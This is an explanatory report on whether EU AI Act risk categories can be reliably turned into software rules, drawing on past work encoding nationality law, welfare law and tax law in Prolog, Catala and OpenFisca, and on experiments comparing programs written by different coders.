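# Can legal risk categories for AI systems be reliably encoded as software rules?

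## What are AI risk categories, and what would it mean to encode them?

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its provisions start to apply in stages until August 2028. The Act sorts AI systems by the risk they pose to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a company's obligations depend on how its system is classified. A firm that makes a spam filter has almost no obligations, while one that makes software for ranking job applicants has to manage risks, document the system and arrange for human oversight. A firm that sells a social scoring system may be breaking the law.

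The company that makes an AI system is initially responsible for deciding which legal category it belongs to. Most companies in the EU are small or medium-sized, and many will have no specialist in AI regulation. Software that takes in facts about an AI system and returns its legal category is therefore attractive. Several such tools already exist, including one from the European Commission, the EU's executive. How far anyone can trust them depends on what the categories are like and what exactly the software has to do.

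### Why the law sorts by risk

The European Commission's introductory web page, *AI Act*, argues that most AI systems pose little or no risk and can be useful, but that a minority create dangers older laws don't address well enough. For example, if nobody can find out why an AI system reached its result in a hiring decision or an application for a public benefit, it is hard to tell whether someone was unfairly disadvantaged. Sorting systems by risk lets lawmakers impose duties on the riskier ones and leave the rest mostly alone.

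A company classifying its product under the EU AI Act rarely has to calculate risk, even though Article 3 defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that the EU legislature assessed the risks itself, in the abstract, and wrote the results into the law as descriptions of practices and uses. The company mostly checks whether its system fits a description, which is easier to automate than weighing harms. But some rules still require weighing harm. One ban, for instance, covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerabilities only if significant harm is at least reasonably likely, and Gasiola and colleagues found no official method for making such assessments.

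### The categories and what follows from them

The duties fall mainly on two kinds of organisation. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system. A bank that buys credit-scoring software is a deployer, and the firm that sold it is the provider.

A deployer can take on a provider's duties in three ways, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026): by putting its own name on a high-risk system, by substantially modifying one, or by changing the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, gives the example of a company that repurposes a standard language model to screen recruits. An organisation can also hold several roles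 at once, in which case artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (2025) instructs it to go through the questions once for each role.

Article 5 prohibits some practices outright. The Commission counts nine:

- harmful manipulation and deception
- exploiting people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring
- predicting whether an individual will commit a crime
- scraping the internet or CCTV footage to build facial recognition databases
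- emotion recognition in workplaces and schools
- using biometric data to infer certain protected characteristics
- real-time biometric identification by law enforcement in public places
- generating intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material

Some of the bans have exceptions. Where none applies, no amount of paperwork makes the practice lawful.

Article 6 deals with high-risk systems, which companies may sell and use if they meet certain requirements. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) lists risk management, data governance, transparency, human oversight and registration in an EU database. According to Mills, deployers must also give trained people the means to monitor the system and intervene, keep its logs for at least six months, and notify workers and their representatives before using it in a workplace.

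An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. The first concerns products covered by the existing EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. A system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product must be assessed by an outside body. The second concerns the uses listed in Annex III, in areas such as education, employment, credit and law enforcement. A system with one of these uses is high-risk unless Article 6(3) exempts it because it poses no significant risk.

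Article 50 also imposes transparency duties. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*, providers must inform people that they are interacting with an AI system and add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. Deployers must inform people exposed to deep fakes, AI-generated publications on matters of public interest, or emotion recognition and biometric categorisation.

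AI systems that match none of these descriptions are left almost unregulated. Their makers may sign up to voluntary codes of conduct, and Article 4 still requires providers and deployers of any AI system to take some measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. Separate rules govern general-purpose AI models, the large models on which many different applications run. Those rules depend on what a model can do, which is a different classification problem.

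### Why the four-level pyramid misleads

Popular accounts, including the Commission's web page, draw this scheme as a pyramid with four levels: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or no risk. The pyramid is misleading for someone about to write software because it suggests that every system belongs to exactly one level.

The same emotion recognition software can fall into several risk categories, depending partly on how it is used. Suppose a company sells software that reads customers' moods from a shop's cameras. Emotion recognition is an Annex III use, so the system is high-risk, and the shop must also tell customers about it under Article 50. The "high" and "limited" levels of the pyramid therefore both apply. If the company sells the same software, with no change to the code, to an employer for monitoring staff, Article 5 bans that use unless it is for medical or safety reasons.

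Gasiola and colleagues drop "limited risk" from their list of levels, arguing that legal scholars do not regard it as a distinct level. The wording of the Act supports them. Article 1, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, lists prohibitions, requirements for high-risk systems and transparency rules as separate items, without ranking them.

The two routes into the high-risk category also overlap. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, specifies which assessment procedure a provider follows when a system qualifies by both. High-risk systems do not all carry the same duties. For products in Section B of Annex I, where the 2026 amendment put machinery, only a handful of the Act's articles apply directly, and the remaining requirements are to come through the law for each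 sector.

A program therefore needs to list which provisions apply, on what ground, and to which organisation in which role. A single "risk level" field with four permitted values could not record all of this, however well the rules were written.

### Three kinds of automation

An encoding is a version of a legal rule written so that a computer can apply it to stated facts. A simple example is "if the provider intends the system for evaluating job candidates, then the system has an Annex III use." Such explicit rules are the oldest way to automate a legal classification. The same inputs always give the same output, and a lawyer who disagrees can point to the line they think is wrong. The EU AI Act Risk Classifier's *Methodology*, which documents an anonymous web tool of no official standing, shows a typical design. If a system matches an Article 5 practice, the program classifies it as "prohibited"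 and stops. Otherwise, the program checks both high-risk routes and can report both.

A questionnaire looks similar and usually relies on explicit rules, but a human supplies the answers. One example is the European Commission's *EU AI Act Compliance Checker*, which is still in beta. Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank, describes it as an aid to an initial assessment, based on information the user provides. The user therefore does much of the legal work. Someone who has to say whether a product contains a "safety component" needs to know what the Act means by the term, and a definition beside the question helps only partly.

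A statistical or language model can assign the category without anyone writing down the rule. A developer may train a classifier on descriptions that lawyers have labelled, or give a general language model a product description and ask it for the category. The great advantage is that such a model accepts ordinary prose, so it can work directly from a manual or a sales brochure. But two wordings of the same description may produce different categories, and the model's explanation may not reflect how it arrived at the result. Developers can also combine the approaches by using a language model to fill in the answers from which explicit rules derive the category.

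### Deriving the category and settling the facts

Deriving a category from agreed facts and establishing what the facts are differ a good deal in difficulty, but discussions of automated classification tend to conflate the two tasks.

Most of the classification depends on a system's intended purpose, which Article 3(12) defines as the use the provider intends, as shown by the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A firm might sell a "meeting assistant for HR teams" whose terms of service exclude recruitment but whose demonstration video shows it ranking candidates after their interviews. The small rule above gives the right result once someone decides whether the firm intends the product for evaluating candidates, but it doesn't help them decide. A program given only the terms of service would apply the rule correctly to a false premise and conclude that there is no Annex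 III use.

Under the Commission's draft guidelines, an exclusion in the terms of service does not count if the provider's examples or product positioning in effect promote the excluded use. The guidelines also treat high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider's materials present the system as good for almost anything and do not consistently rule those uses out. Applying these rules means reading all of a provider's materials together and assessing the overall impression, which takes more judgment than a yes-or-no check.

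Settling the facts also involves deciding whether they fit the law's words, and some of those words have no fixed boundary. For example, EU legislators rewrote the definition of "safety component" in 2026 because, they said, the original was not clear enough for providers to tell whether their systems qualified. Showing that a program can find the right category from a tidy list of facts therefore tests only half of the job, and probably the easier half.

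### Five tests of reliability

Reliability here depends on five tests, so a high score on a set of examples is not enough. A tool can do well on some of the tests and fail others.

Most obviously, the software should be faithful to the law, returning the category that a competent authority or court would assign. This is hard to measure at present. The draft guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The high-risk rules do not apply yet either, so there are no enforcement decisions under them to compare a tool's results with. Testers have to rely on the Commission's examples or on expert opinion.

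Agreement requires that two teams of coders who encode the same article produce programs that give the same results, and that two users who describe the same AI system get the same answer from one program. Agreement is of little use without fidelity, because a tool that classified every system as high-risk would produce perfect agreement.

Resistance to gaming matters because high-risk status is expensive, so the person answering the questions usually has a stake in the result. Providers and deployers who choose how to measure their own risk may adjust whatever the method measures until the system comes out in a lower category, which Gasiola and colleagues call "risk hacking."

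A classifier also has to stay up to date. The Commission must review the Annex III uses every year. Under certain conditions, it can add, change or remove them, and alter the terms of the Article 6(3) exemption, without a full new legislative procedure. The anonymous classifier's methodology page is already slightly out of date. It gives 2 February 2025 as the only application date for the Article 5 bans, although the newest of them started to apply only on 2 December 2026.

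Finally, someone must be accountable for a wrong result. Under the draft guidelines, the provider is responsible for the assessment, and market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce product rules, supervise it. The Czech Telecommunication Office warns that the European Commission's checker gives neither legal advice nor an official Commission position, and recommends taking the output to a lawyer. In its *Legal notice* for the website that hosts the checker, the Commission accepts no liability for the information there.

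### The legal position in December 2026

The dates below come from Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 and the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The fines come from Mills. Each fine is a maximum, set at the higher of the two figures, or at the lower for small and medium-sized companies.

| Rules | Apply from | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | 2 February 2025; for the bans added in 2026, 2 December 2026 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
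| Transparency duties (Article 50) | 2 August 2026; for the marking of content by systems already on the market by then, 2 December 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| High-risk systems under Annex III | 2 December 2027 | €15 million or 3% |
| High-risk systems under Annex I | 2 August 2028 | €15 million or 3% |

The two dates for the high-risk rules were originally 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. Parliament and Council postponed them because the technical standards that companies need and the national authorities were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and have since published one harmonised standard, on quality management. The others are still in development.

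A high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If one unit was lawfully sold before the cut-off, the exemption also covers later units of the same type and model. A program that determines a company's duties therefore needs the date the first unit went on sale and a record of what the developers have changed since.

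The Commission published its draft guidelines on high-risk classification on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published* noted in June that adoption had no formal timetable. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide from a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission said it would release the final version by the end of 2026. As far as public reports show, the guidelines were still a draft in early December, so a tool that follows them today relies on text the Commission may still change.

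## What happened when earlier laws were turned into programs?

Programmers were translating statutes into explicit rules for computers by the early 1980s. Governments now use programs of this kind to compute taxes and social benefits, but most of the systems meant to give legal advice have disappeared. Much of this difference comes from the kind of law the programmers chose to encode.

### The British Nationality Act

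In the best-known early project, researchers at Imperial College London translated about 50 of the 73 pages of the British Nationality Act 1981, which introduced several new classes of citizenship, into the logic behind Prolog (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986, *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*). In Prolog, the programmer states rules and the computer works out what follows from them. Fariba Sadri, then a student, did the translation in July and August 1983 without expert legal help.

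Under section 1(1), a person born in the United Kingdom after the Act came into force is a British citizen if, at the time of the birth, their father or mother is a British citizen or is settled in the country. In today's Prolog notation, the team's rule looks roughly like this:

```
acquires_citizenship(X, Date, section_1_1) :-
    born_in_uk(X),
    birth_date(X, Date),
    on_or_after_commencement(Date),
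    parent_of(P, X),
    qualifies(P, Date).

qualifies(P, Date) :- british_citizen(P, Date).
qualifies(P, Date) :- settled_in_uk(P, Date).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", a comma means "and", and the capitalised words are variables. `qualifies` has two rules because a parent can qualify in two ways.

Prolog works backwards from the conclusion. To find out whether Peter is a citizen, it checks each condition for citizenship in turn, and a condition may lead to further rules with their own conditions. When it needs a fact that no rule can supply, such as a date of birth, a companion program called APES asks the user. In the article's sample session, the user enters that Peter was born in the UK on 3 May 1983 and that his father is William, then answers a series of questions about William. The user can type "why" to see the rule that led to a question, or "how" at the end to see the steps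 behind the answer.

The team developed its rules by trial and error. Section 1(3) covers people who are not citizens under the first two subsections, so the program had to record which subsection made someone a citizen and when. Section 47 lets illegitimate children become legitimate when their parents marry, which affects who counts as a father. The program therefore had to attach a date to parenthood too, and every rule that mentioned parents had to change. Once there were hundreds of rules, Sergot and colleagues found that whether a change was easy was largely luck, an early sign of how hard maintenance would be. By December 1983 they had about 150 rules on acquiring citizenship running on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory. They estimated that the complete Act needed about 500.

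### Missing facts and vague words

Statutes often give a general rule and then list exceptions, so a program needs a way to conclude that no exception applies. Prolog does this through "negation as failure", which treats "not Q" as true when every way of showing Q has failed. In effect, it assumes anything unknown is false. This assumption was reasonable for most exceptions in the Nationality Act, since a person is normally outside an exception unless someone can show otherwise.

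Negation as failure, which treats anything a program cannot prove as false, gave the wrong result for abandoned babies. Under section 1(2), a newborn found abandoned in the UK counts as having been born there to a qualifying parent, "unless the contrary is shown". If nobody knows who the parents are, a program that uses negation as failure throughout cannot prove that the baby has a qualifying parent. It therefore concludes that the baby has none, treats the contrary as shown, and withholds the citizenship that the Act is meant to grant. Sergot and colleagues had no good general solution. They made the user supply the fact that neither parent qualified, and only after both parents had been identified. They also noticed that if the parents turned up later and neither qualified, the child would have to lose citizenship, and the Act contained no provision for that.

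Anyone encoding the AI Act faces the same problem. If a program cannot establish that a system has an Annex III use, negation as failure produces "not high-risk", even if the only reason is that nobody entered the sales brochure. The same method gives a sensible default for the Article 6(3) exemption, because a system with an Annex III use stays high-risk until someone shows that the exemption applies. The programmer therefore has to decide what a missing answer means for each condition, which is a legal decision about who has to prove what.

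The Nationality Act uses vague phrases such as "good character" and "sufficient knowledge of English" without defining them. The team took the simplest approach, which was to assume that each vague condition holds and include it in the answer, for example "Peter is a citizen if he is of good character." This caused few problems because the vague phrases appear only at the lowest level of the Act's definitions. Citizenship questions depend mostly on where and when people were born and what status their parents had.

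COHUBICOL's *The British Nationality Act as a logic program (Sergot et al. 1986)* (2022), an assessment by a research project on law and computing, points out that a user who answers the question may read such a term differently from the courts and tribunals, which alone can settle its meaning with authority. The shortcut would also help an AI provider much less than it helped Peter, because the answer "Your system is exempt if it poses no significant risk" would still leave the provider to work out whether its system poses a significant risk.

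### Leith's attack

Philip Leith, who had just moved from computer science to a law school, attacked the project in a 1986 article, "Fundamental Errors in Legal Logic Programming". The dispute became heated enough to reach *The Guardian*, and the journal that published the article felt it had to distance itself from the piece. Leith restated his case with hindsight in *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System* (2010).

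The weaker half of Leith's attack concerns logic. Logicians disagree about how to interpret "if … then", and he objects that the Imperial team adopted one reading without defending it. He also accuses them of using counterfactuals to represent legal causation, but he applies the word to any if-then statement. Sergot and colleagues used it more narrowly, for phrases about someone who would have become a citizen had he not died. They admitted that these phrases were hard, and wrote separate rules for the living and the dead, which they found extremely tedious.

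In the stronger half, which is about law, Leith argues that the builders of legal expert systems, programs meant to reproduce a specialist's advice, assumed that a statute has a core meaning which someone can extract and write down. But the barristers he and John Morison interviewed valued knowledge of procedure above knowledge of the rules, and one told them that almost every case depends on the judge. Another, who handled licensing disputes, said that earlier cases had defined every word of the statute, because the businesses involved had enough money at stake to fight over tiny points. Leith asks readers to imagine two litigants presenting a judge with conflicting printouts. He also doubts that lawyers ever wanted such systems. One program for sentencing in magistrates' courts never got past the demonstration stage, and he thinks most "working" systems were little more than checklists.

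Sergot and colleagues had claimed less than Leith's criticism implied. They wrote that they had not addressed the much harder problem of simulating legal reasoning and never meant to build a fully functional system. They chose the Nationality Act because it was fairly self-contained and, in the summer of 1983, had no case law. They tested the program on only a limited number of real and hypothetical people. Leith does show that the group's leader, Robert Kowalski, made bigger claims elsewhere, quoting his 1980 declaration that first-order predicate logic was the only language suitable for representing information. In 2001 Kowalski conceded that logic programming had not lived up to some of its most ambitious promises. Leith's criticism therefore applies more to the logic programming movement than to this program.

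Others in the field came to accept part of it. In *The Legal Applications of Logic Programming Workshop at the ICLP 94 Conference*, Tiscornia (1995) reviewed more than ten years of projects, most of them European, and concluded that a decision follows mechanically from facts, norms and definitions only in clear cases. For the AI Act, the licensing barrister's evidence is the most worrying, because companies will have just as much reason to fight over words like "safety component".

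### A larger and messier law

In *Logic Programming for Large Scale Applications in Law*, Bench-Capon, Robinson and colleagues on the Imperial team also concede that the laws they had encoded so far, including the Nationality Act, were small, clearly written and self-contained, and might be "atypically amenable" to their method. So in April 1986 they started on Supplementary Benefit, a British welfare payment whose rules filled some 600 pages across an Act and ten sets of regulations.

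The parts of the law were hard to separate. One clause of the Act excludes medical and dental needs from the requirements that count towards a claim, but also allows regulations to add or remove items without limit. A programmer who encodes the exclusion faithfully may still have written a false rule, and has to search all the regulations to find out.

The clerks who decided claims had no formal legal training. They worked from an official handbook, the S-Manual, which was about as long as the legislation and summarised the relevant case law. Officials amended the handbook and the legislation separately, so nobody could guarantee that the two agreed. Other teams on the same government-funded programme built their tools from handbooks. The Imperial team wanted to encode the legislation itself once, in a neutral form, and then add whatever clerks or claimants' advisers needed. They admitted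 that the additions might come to differ so much from the shared core that separate programs would have been just as good.

Builders of AI Act tools have a similar choice between the Regulation and the Commission's draft guidelines. A tool based on the guidelines can offer users concrete examples, but it will be wrong wherever the Court of Justice later disagrees with the Commission. The Imperial team also sketched a more modest program that may suit the AI Act better. It would check a clerk's assessment against the encoded rules and point out any disagreement for the clerk to resolve.

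### French taxes and benefits

Rules for calculating amounts of money have done better. In *Catala*, Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) use "computational law" to mean areas such as tax, pensions and family benefits, where the law defines its terms well and human judgment is generally not expected. They contrast these areas with fitting a real situation into a legal category, for which they think a general system "remains an elusive prospect". Applying the AI Act mainly involves fitting systems into categories.

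Some software that encodes laws has been fragile. France processed its income tax returns with a system designed in 1990, which had 80,000 lines in the tax authority's own language and 6,000 lines of hand-written patches in C. *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* presents Mlang, an open-source compiler (a program that translates code into another form) built to replace that setup. Its developers reverse-engineered the meaning of the old language, removed the need for the C patches, and checked the results against the authority's private test cases. The authority then began moving its production system to Mlang. However, the developers worked from the existing code rather than the tax statutes. If the old code applied the law incorrectly somewhere and no test case covered the point, the new system would repeat the mistake.

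OpenFisca, another French project, is an open-source engine in which programmers write tax and benefit rules as formulas with dated parameters. It powered Mes Aides, a website where residents could estimate which benefits they were entitled to. Digital Government Hub's *Project Snapshot* (2022) reports that a government incubator launched the site in 2014 to deal with unclaimed benefits, and that it became part of a broader platform in 2020 after disputes inside the government over authority. Mes Aides only gave estimates, and the benefits agencies still made the decisions. Results from the Commission's AI Act checker are similarly non-binding.

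The most careful attempt to keep program and statute together is Catala, a programming language that Merigoux and colleagues designed for legislation. Their main example is section 121 of the US Internal Revenue Code, which lets people who sell their home leave the profit out of their taxable income. The general limit is $250,000. A later paragraph substitutes $500,000 for certain married couples who file a joint return, and another cancels the benefit for anyone who already used it for a different sale in the previous two years. Most programming languages push the programmer to put the special cases first and the general case last, which reverses the order of the statute. In Catala, the programmer keeps the statute's order and marks the later rule as an exception. In simplified form:

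```
limit = $250,000

exception to the rule above,
if the couple file jointly and meet the three conditions:
    limit = $500,000
```

When an exception's conditions hold, the program applies it instead of the general rule. If two exceptions apply and neither has priority, the program reports a conflict instead of picking one. This approach is based on prioritised default logic, in which a rule has the form *a : b / c*. The conclusion *c* follows if *a* holds and *b* is consistent with everything known. Here *a* is the qualifying sale, *b* is the assumption that no exception applies, and *c* is the $250,000 limit. When several rules could apply, their priority order determines which one applies.

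A Catala file places each paragraph of the law next to its code, so a lawyer can check them together. Using this method, Merigoux and colleagues encoded French family benefits in about 1,500 lines. When they compared their results with OpenFisca's, they found a discrepancy and traced it to a bug in the official implementation.

Article 6 of the AI Act has the same layered form. Systems with a use listed in Annex III are high-risk by default. Article 6(3) exempts some of them, but those that profile people remain high-risk. Catala could express this pattern of rules and exceptions without difficulty, so the Act must be hard to encode for other reasons.

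### What the housing-benefit project found

The largest published test of Catala concerns French housing benefits, which pay about €18 billion a year to more than 5.5 million recipients. The rules contain six modes of calculation, four formulas and many special cases. In *Règles, calcul et politique*, Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani (2022) wanted to compare the benefits agency's software with the law. The agency had published only the older of its two programs, and the researchers found that code unreadable, so they wrote their own version from the legal texts.

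The team turned 106 pages of law into 7,000 lines of code. A lawyer and a programmer worked side by side for 50 hours, and the team spent another 120 hours on legal research and other programming tasks. The team estimated the total effort at one and a half to two months of one person's work. That is little work for encoding a benefit of this size, but it leaves out connecting the code to the agency's records and keeping it current.

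The work exposed errors in the law itself. One ministerial order gave an amount as €459 instead of €59.47, and another lacked a table of parameters. The researchers reported both, and an order of 29 July 2022 corrected them. A misplaced figure is easy to recognise once someone tries to calculate with it, but an ambiguous definition in the AI Act would not show up this way, because a program runs on either reading.

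Merigoux and colleagues also found unnoticed small decisions by the agency's programmers. The online form asked for a child's date of conception, which is medical information, probably because that made the calculation easier. It also simplified family situations in a way that could confuse the people filling it in. *Rules, Computation and Politics*, an article on the same study, sorts such choices into imprecision, simplification and "invisibilization". An AI Act questionnaire could easily contain similar choices. Shortening "intended to be used to evaluate candidates" to "Does your system make hiring decisions?" narrows the category, so a provider of ranking software may answer no in good faith.

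The benefits agency and the housing ministry's engineers had more power over these rules than an outsider would expect. The engineers wrote the regulations and rewrote whatever the agency said was impossible to implement. The ministries that supervised the agency had neither access to its source code nor the expertise to inspect it. The agency itself chose the targets that the ministries set for improving its software.

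Merigoux (2023) observes in *Experience report* that few academic projects have tried to reproduce a program that a public administration already runs, and that most have encoded areas of law nobody had automated before. Encoding a new area of law shows that its rules can be written as code, but it provides much less evidence that the code is correct, because there is no working system to compare it with.

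Government adoption of Catala is still under way. The language has reached version 1.0.0, and OCaml's *package catala* describes it as adapted to tax and benefit legislation. Université Paris-Saclay's *The “Catala” project receives the Scientific Interdisciplinarity Award* (2026) reports two proofs of concept, one with the family benefits agency and one with the tax authority. Researchers have also begun testing language models that draft Catala code from tax law, and early results are promising.

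### Writing the law and the code together

If translating finished statutes is error-prone, governments could write the code while they draft the law. New Zealand's government explored this idea in 2018 under the name Better Rules. It put policy staff, lawyers, legislative drafters, programmers and service designers in one team to develop a set of rules. Merigoux (2023), in *Scoping AI & Law Projects*, quotes two advocates of the method, who want such teams to draft human-readable and machine-readable versions at the same time and test both with the people affected before publication.

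The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, took up the idea in a 2020 working paper by James Mohun and Alex Roberts. *Cracking the Code* called rules as code a "fundamental transformation" of how governments make rules. COHUBICOL, which quotes the paper, finds no consensus on what rules as code is or should be. The term covers anything from an official encoding published with a statute to a habit of drafting more clearly.

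*Legislation as Code for New Zealand* (2021), by Tom Barraclough, Hamish Fraser and Curtis Barnes, describes real uses for encoding laws but argues against giving the code the force of legislation. Its reasoning is that code expresses someone's interpretation of the law, and courts must remain free to find that interpretation wrong. This seems right for the AI Act as well. If an encoding of the Act had legal force, its classifications would be correct by definition, and its programmers would be deciding what the Act means.

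Merigoux objects to drafting law and code together for a more political reason. The method has the lawmaker, the administration and the people subject to the law work together, and he asks what happens when their interests conflict. Parliaments and the separation of powers exist partly to deal with such conflicts. The objection has less force where a parliament still debates and votes on the text. The French housing rules also weigh against it, because the agency that ran the software was already shaping the law out of public view. The objection is more serious for AI regulation, because the companies best able to help write and test the code are the ones that would have to pay if a system were classified as high-risk.

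By 2026 the rules-as-code movement had produced more pilots and drafting guidance than official code in daily use. According to Merigoux, Denmark now requires "digital-ready" legislation, and the OECD and the European Commission support similar initiatives. He describes the practical results of the wider research field since the 1980s as "not much". He thinks its researchers wanted models that could do everything. They either simplified the law until the model became much less useful, or added so much real legal practice that nobody could run or maintain the model.

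EU legislators adopted the AI Act without an official encoding, and the Commission's checker came afterwards, so it is too late to draft the Act's present text and code together.

### Colorado and other failures

Benefits law is well suited to automation, but programmers can still get it badly wrong. In September 2004 the US state of Colorado introduced the Colorado Benefits Management System, which decided eligibility for programmes such as Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. According to the law professor Danielle Citron in *Technological Due Process* (2008), programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the system by April 2007. One denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer based on income and asset limits that were in neither federal nor state law.

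Citron's main objection is that Colorado's programmers changed policy by mistranslating it into code, without being subject to the procedure that normally requires an agency to announce a policy change and let the public comment. Australia's Robodebt scheme failed differently, because the method of calculating welfare debts that the government automated was itself unlawful.

Payroll and relief payments have gone wrong too. Merigoux and colleagues describe the French military's pay system, which had to handle 174 bonuses and supplements. Three attempts to modernise it failed, and the state scrapped the new system after some families received three cents and others learned years later that they owed enormous sums. In the United States, a faulty implementation by the tax authority left nearly a million people with the wrong Covid relief payment or none. The programming conference ECOOP (2026)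 lists the French case with Canada's Phoenix payroll system as evidence that governments should treat such programs as critical software.

In these cases people noticed that money was missing and complained. An AI Act classifier that errs towards "not high-risk" would give its user a welcome answer, and the people with a reason to object, such as job applicants ranked by an AI system, will usually never see the classification. Because these errors save providers money, they could last for years, whereas errors that cost providers money would come to light quickly.

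### How far AI risk categories resemble taxes and benefits

Some provisions of the AI Act look like tax law. A program can determine which application date governs a system, whether the first unit went on sale before the cut-off, and the maximum fine for a given turnover. Programmers can encode these provisions about as confidently as the French tax thresholds, provided someone updates the figures.

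The Act's lists also have a fixed number of entries, but the number of products that might arguably fall under each one is open. Annex I names particular EU laws, and Annex III names particular areas and uses. In a benefits system, a list is often enough to decide a case. For example, a French flat's address determines its rent zone, and the zone determines the maximum rent that counts. Under Annex III, the reader still has to decide whether a product that summarises interviews "evaluates" candidates.

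A bigger difference is where the facts come from. Tax and benefits agencies use wage records, birth certificates and tenancy agreements, which third parties mostly created for other purposes. No register contains an AI system's intended purpose, and the documents that show it come from the company that benefits from a favourable answer. The Nationality Act program also relied on what the user typed in, but checking a birth certificate could reveal a lie about Peter's place of birth.

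Another difference is that the French benefits agency runs the software, decides the claims, and can get an unworkable regulation rewritten, while the AI Act splits these roles between providers, national authorities and the Commission. None of them can declare that a particular encoding represents its decisions.

Mlang's developers could test their program against the tax authority's own test cases, and Catala's developers could compare theirs with an official simulator. Developers of an AI Act program have nothing comparable yet. Merigoux (2022) notes in *The Specification Problem of Legal Expert Systems* that a machine running legal rules cannot reason about the law itself, so the programmer must make sure the code captures both the letter and the intent of the law. Until authorities and courts produce decisions, one of the few checks available is to have several people encode the same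 provision independently and see whether their programs agree. Researchers have run such experiments on other laws.

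## Do different coders turn the same law into the same program?

In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti had 52 programmers write software that issues speeding tickets. Given the same data on one driver, the programs issued very different numbers of tickets, even though a speed limit looks like an ideal law to encode because it is a number and a driver is either above it or not.

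### Counting offences

The data came from the on-board computer of a Toyota Prius during an hour-long commute, and the researchers added a hand-made file of realistic speed limits. The programmers were third-year computer science students at the US military academy at West Point, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), and they had two weeks. The researchers told some of them to implement "the letter of the law" and gave others a detailed written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had checked.

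The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?* reports that the programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. According to *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015), a ticket per reading came to more than 500 tickets for the one-hour trip. The route never had more than two police cars on it and often had none.

The programmers had no trouble comparing the speed with the limit, but they had to decide how to count offences. A car's computer takes readings continuously, and a speed limit doesn't determine whether a minute of speeding is one offence or sixty. Lawmakers had never needed to settle this, because a police officer stops the car once. The programmers also had to choose a tolerance, since police usually overlook a few miles per hour and the Prius went over the limit on hills even with its cruise control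 set correctly. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) attributes much of the variation to such assumptions, including whether a programmer ticketed every violation or tried to follow the intent of the law and let small ones go. When asked, all but one of the students said they would not want to drive under their own programs, and the other would agree if she could exempt herself.

These students had complete facts and no vague words to interpret, but they still had to decide what to count. Someone encoding the AI Act faces the same kind of decision when a company sells a package that screens applicants, schedules interviews and answers staff questions. The Act's duties apply to each AI system, so the coder must decide whether the package is one system or three.

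Shay and colleagues recommend that the responsible public body write a software specification and test the programs rigorously. At the conference they warned governments against outsourcing the coding, because details that look minor may need a decision from someone with the authority to make rules. Many AI Act tools already online come from outsiders who lack that authority.

### Choosing the terms

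In late 2020, Australian researchers working with Data61, part of the national science agency, asked three legally trained research assistants to encode sections of the Copyright Act 1968. The three worked separately for two weeks, with up to seven and a half hours for each week's sections.

The coders used Turnip, a programming language for legal rules. A coder first defines "atoms", statements that can be true or false, such as "the work is a literary work". The coder then combines them into if-then rules and can mark a conclusion as obligatory, permitted, prohibited or exempt.

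In the first week the assistants encoded four exceptions that let people use copyright material without permission, for purposes such as research, parody and news reporting. They began the second week with a two-hour meeting to agree on a list of atoms. Then they separately encoded three other sections, on what copyright covers and what infringes it. The researchers compared the programs in pairs:

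similarity = shared items ÷ average number of items in the two programs

If one coder defines 40 atoms, another defines 60, and five match, the similarity is 5 ÷ 50, or 10%. The researchers then standardised names and tenses, dropped words like "the", repaired rules that would not run, and measured again.

| | Atoms in common | Rules in common |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1, as submitted | 4.3% | 0% |
| Week 1, after cleaning | 39.6% | 16.9% |
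| Week 2 (agreed atoms), as submitted | 57.6% | 1.0% |
| Week 2 (agreed atoms), after cleaning | 84.9% | 38.7% |

Agreeing on terms in advance and cleaning up afterwards removed most of the differences between the coders' atoms, but their rules still differed much more. With only three coders and different sections each week, the exact figures don't mean much, and some of the improvement may come from the change of sections.

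The measure also exaggerates the disagreement, because it compares what the coders wrote instead of what their programs do. Here are two simplified ways to encode the same condition, where `|` means "or":

```
research | study => permitted_purpose
```

```
research => permitted_purpose
study => permitted_purpose
```

The two versions share no rules, yet they always give the same result. To measure how often the assistants' programs gave different results, the researchers would have had to run them all on a large set of cases, but they did only preliminary testing against selected court decisions.

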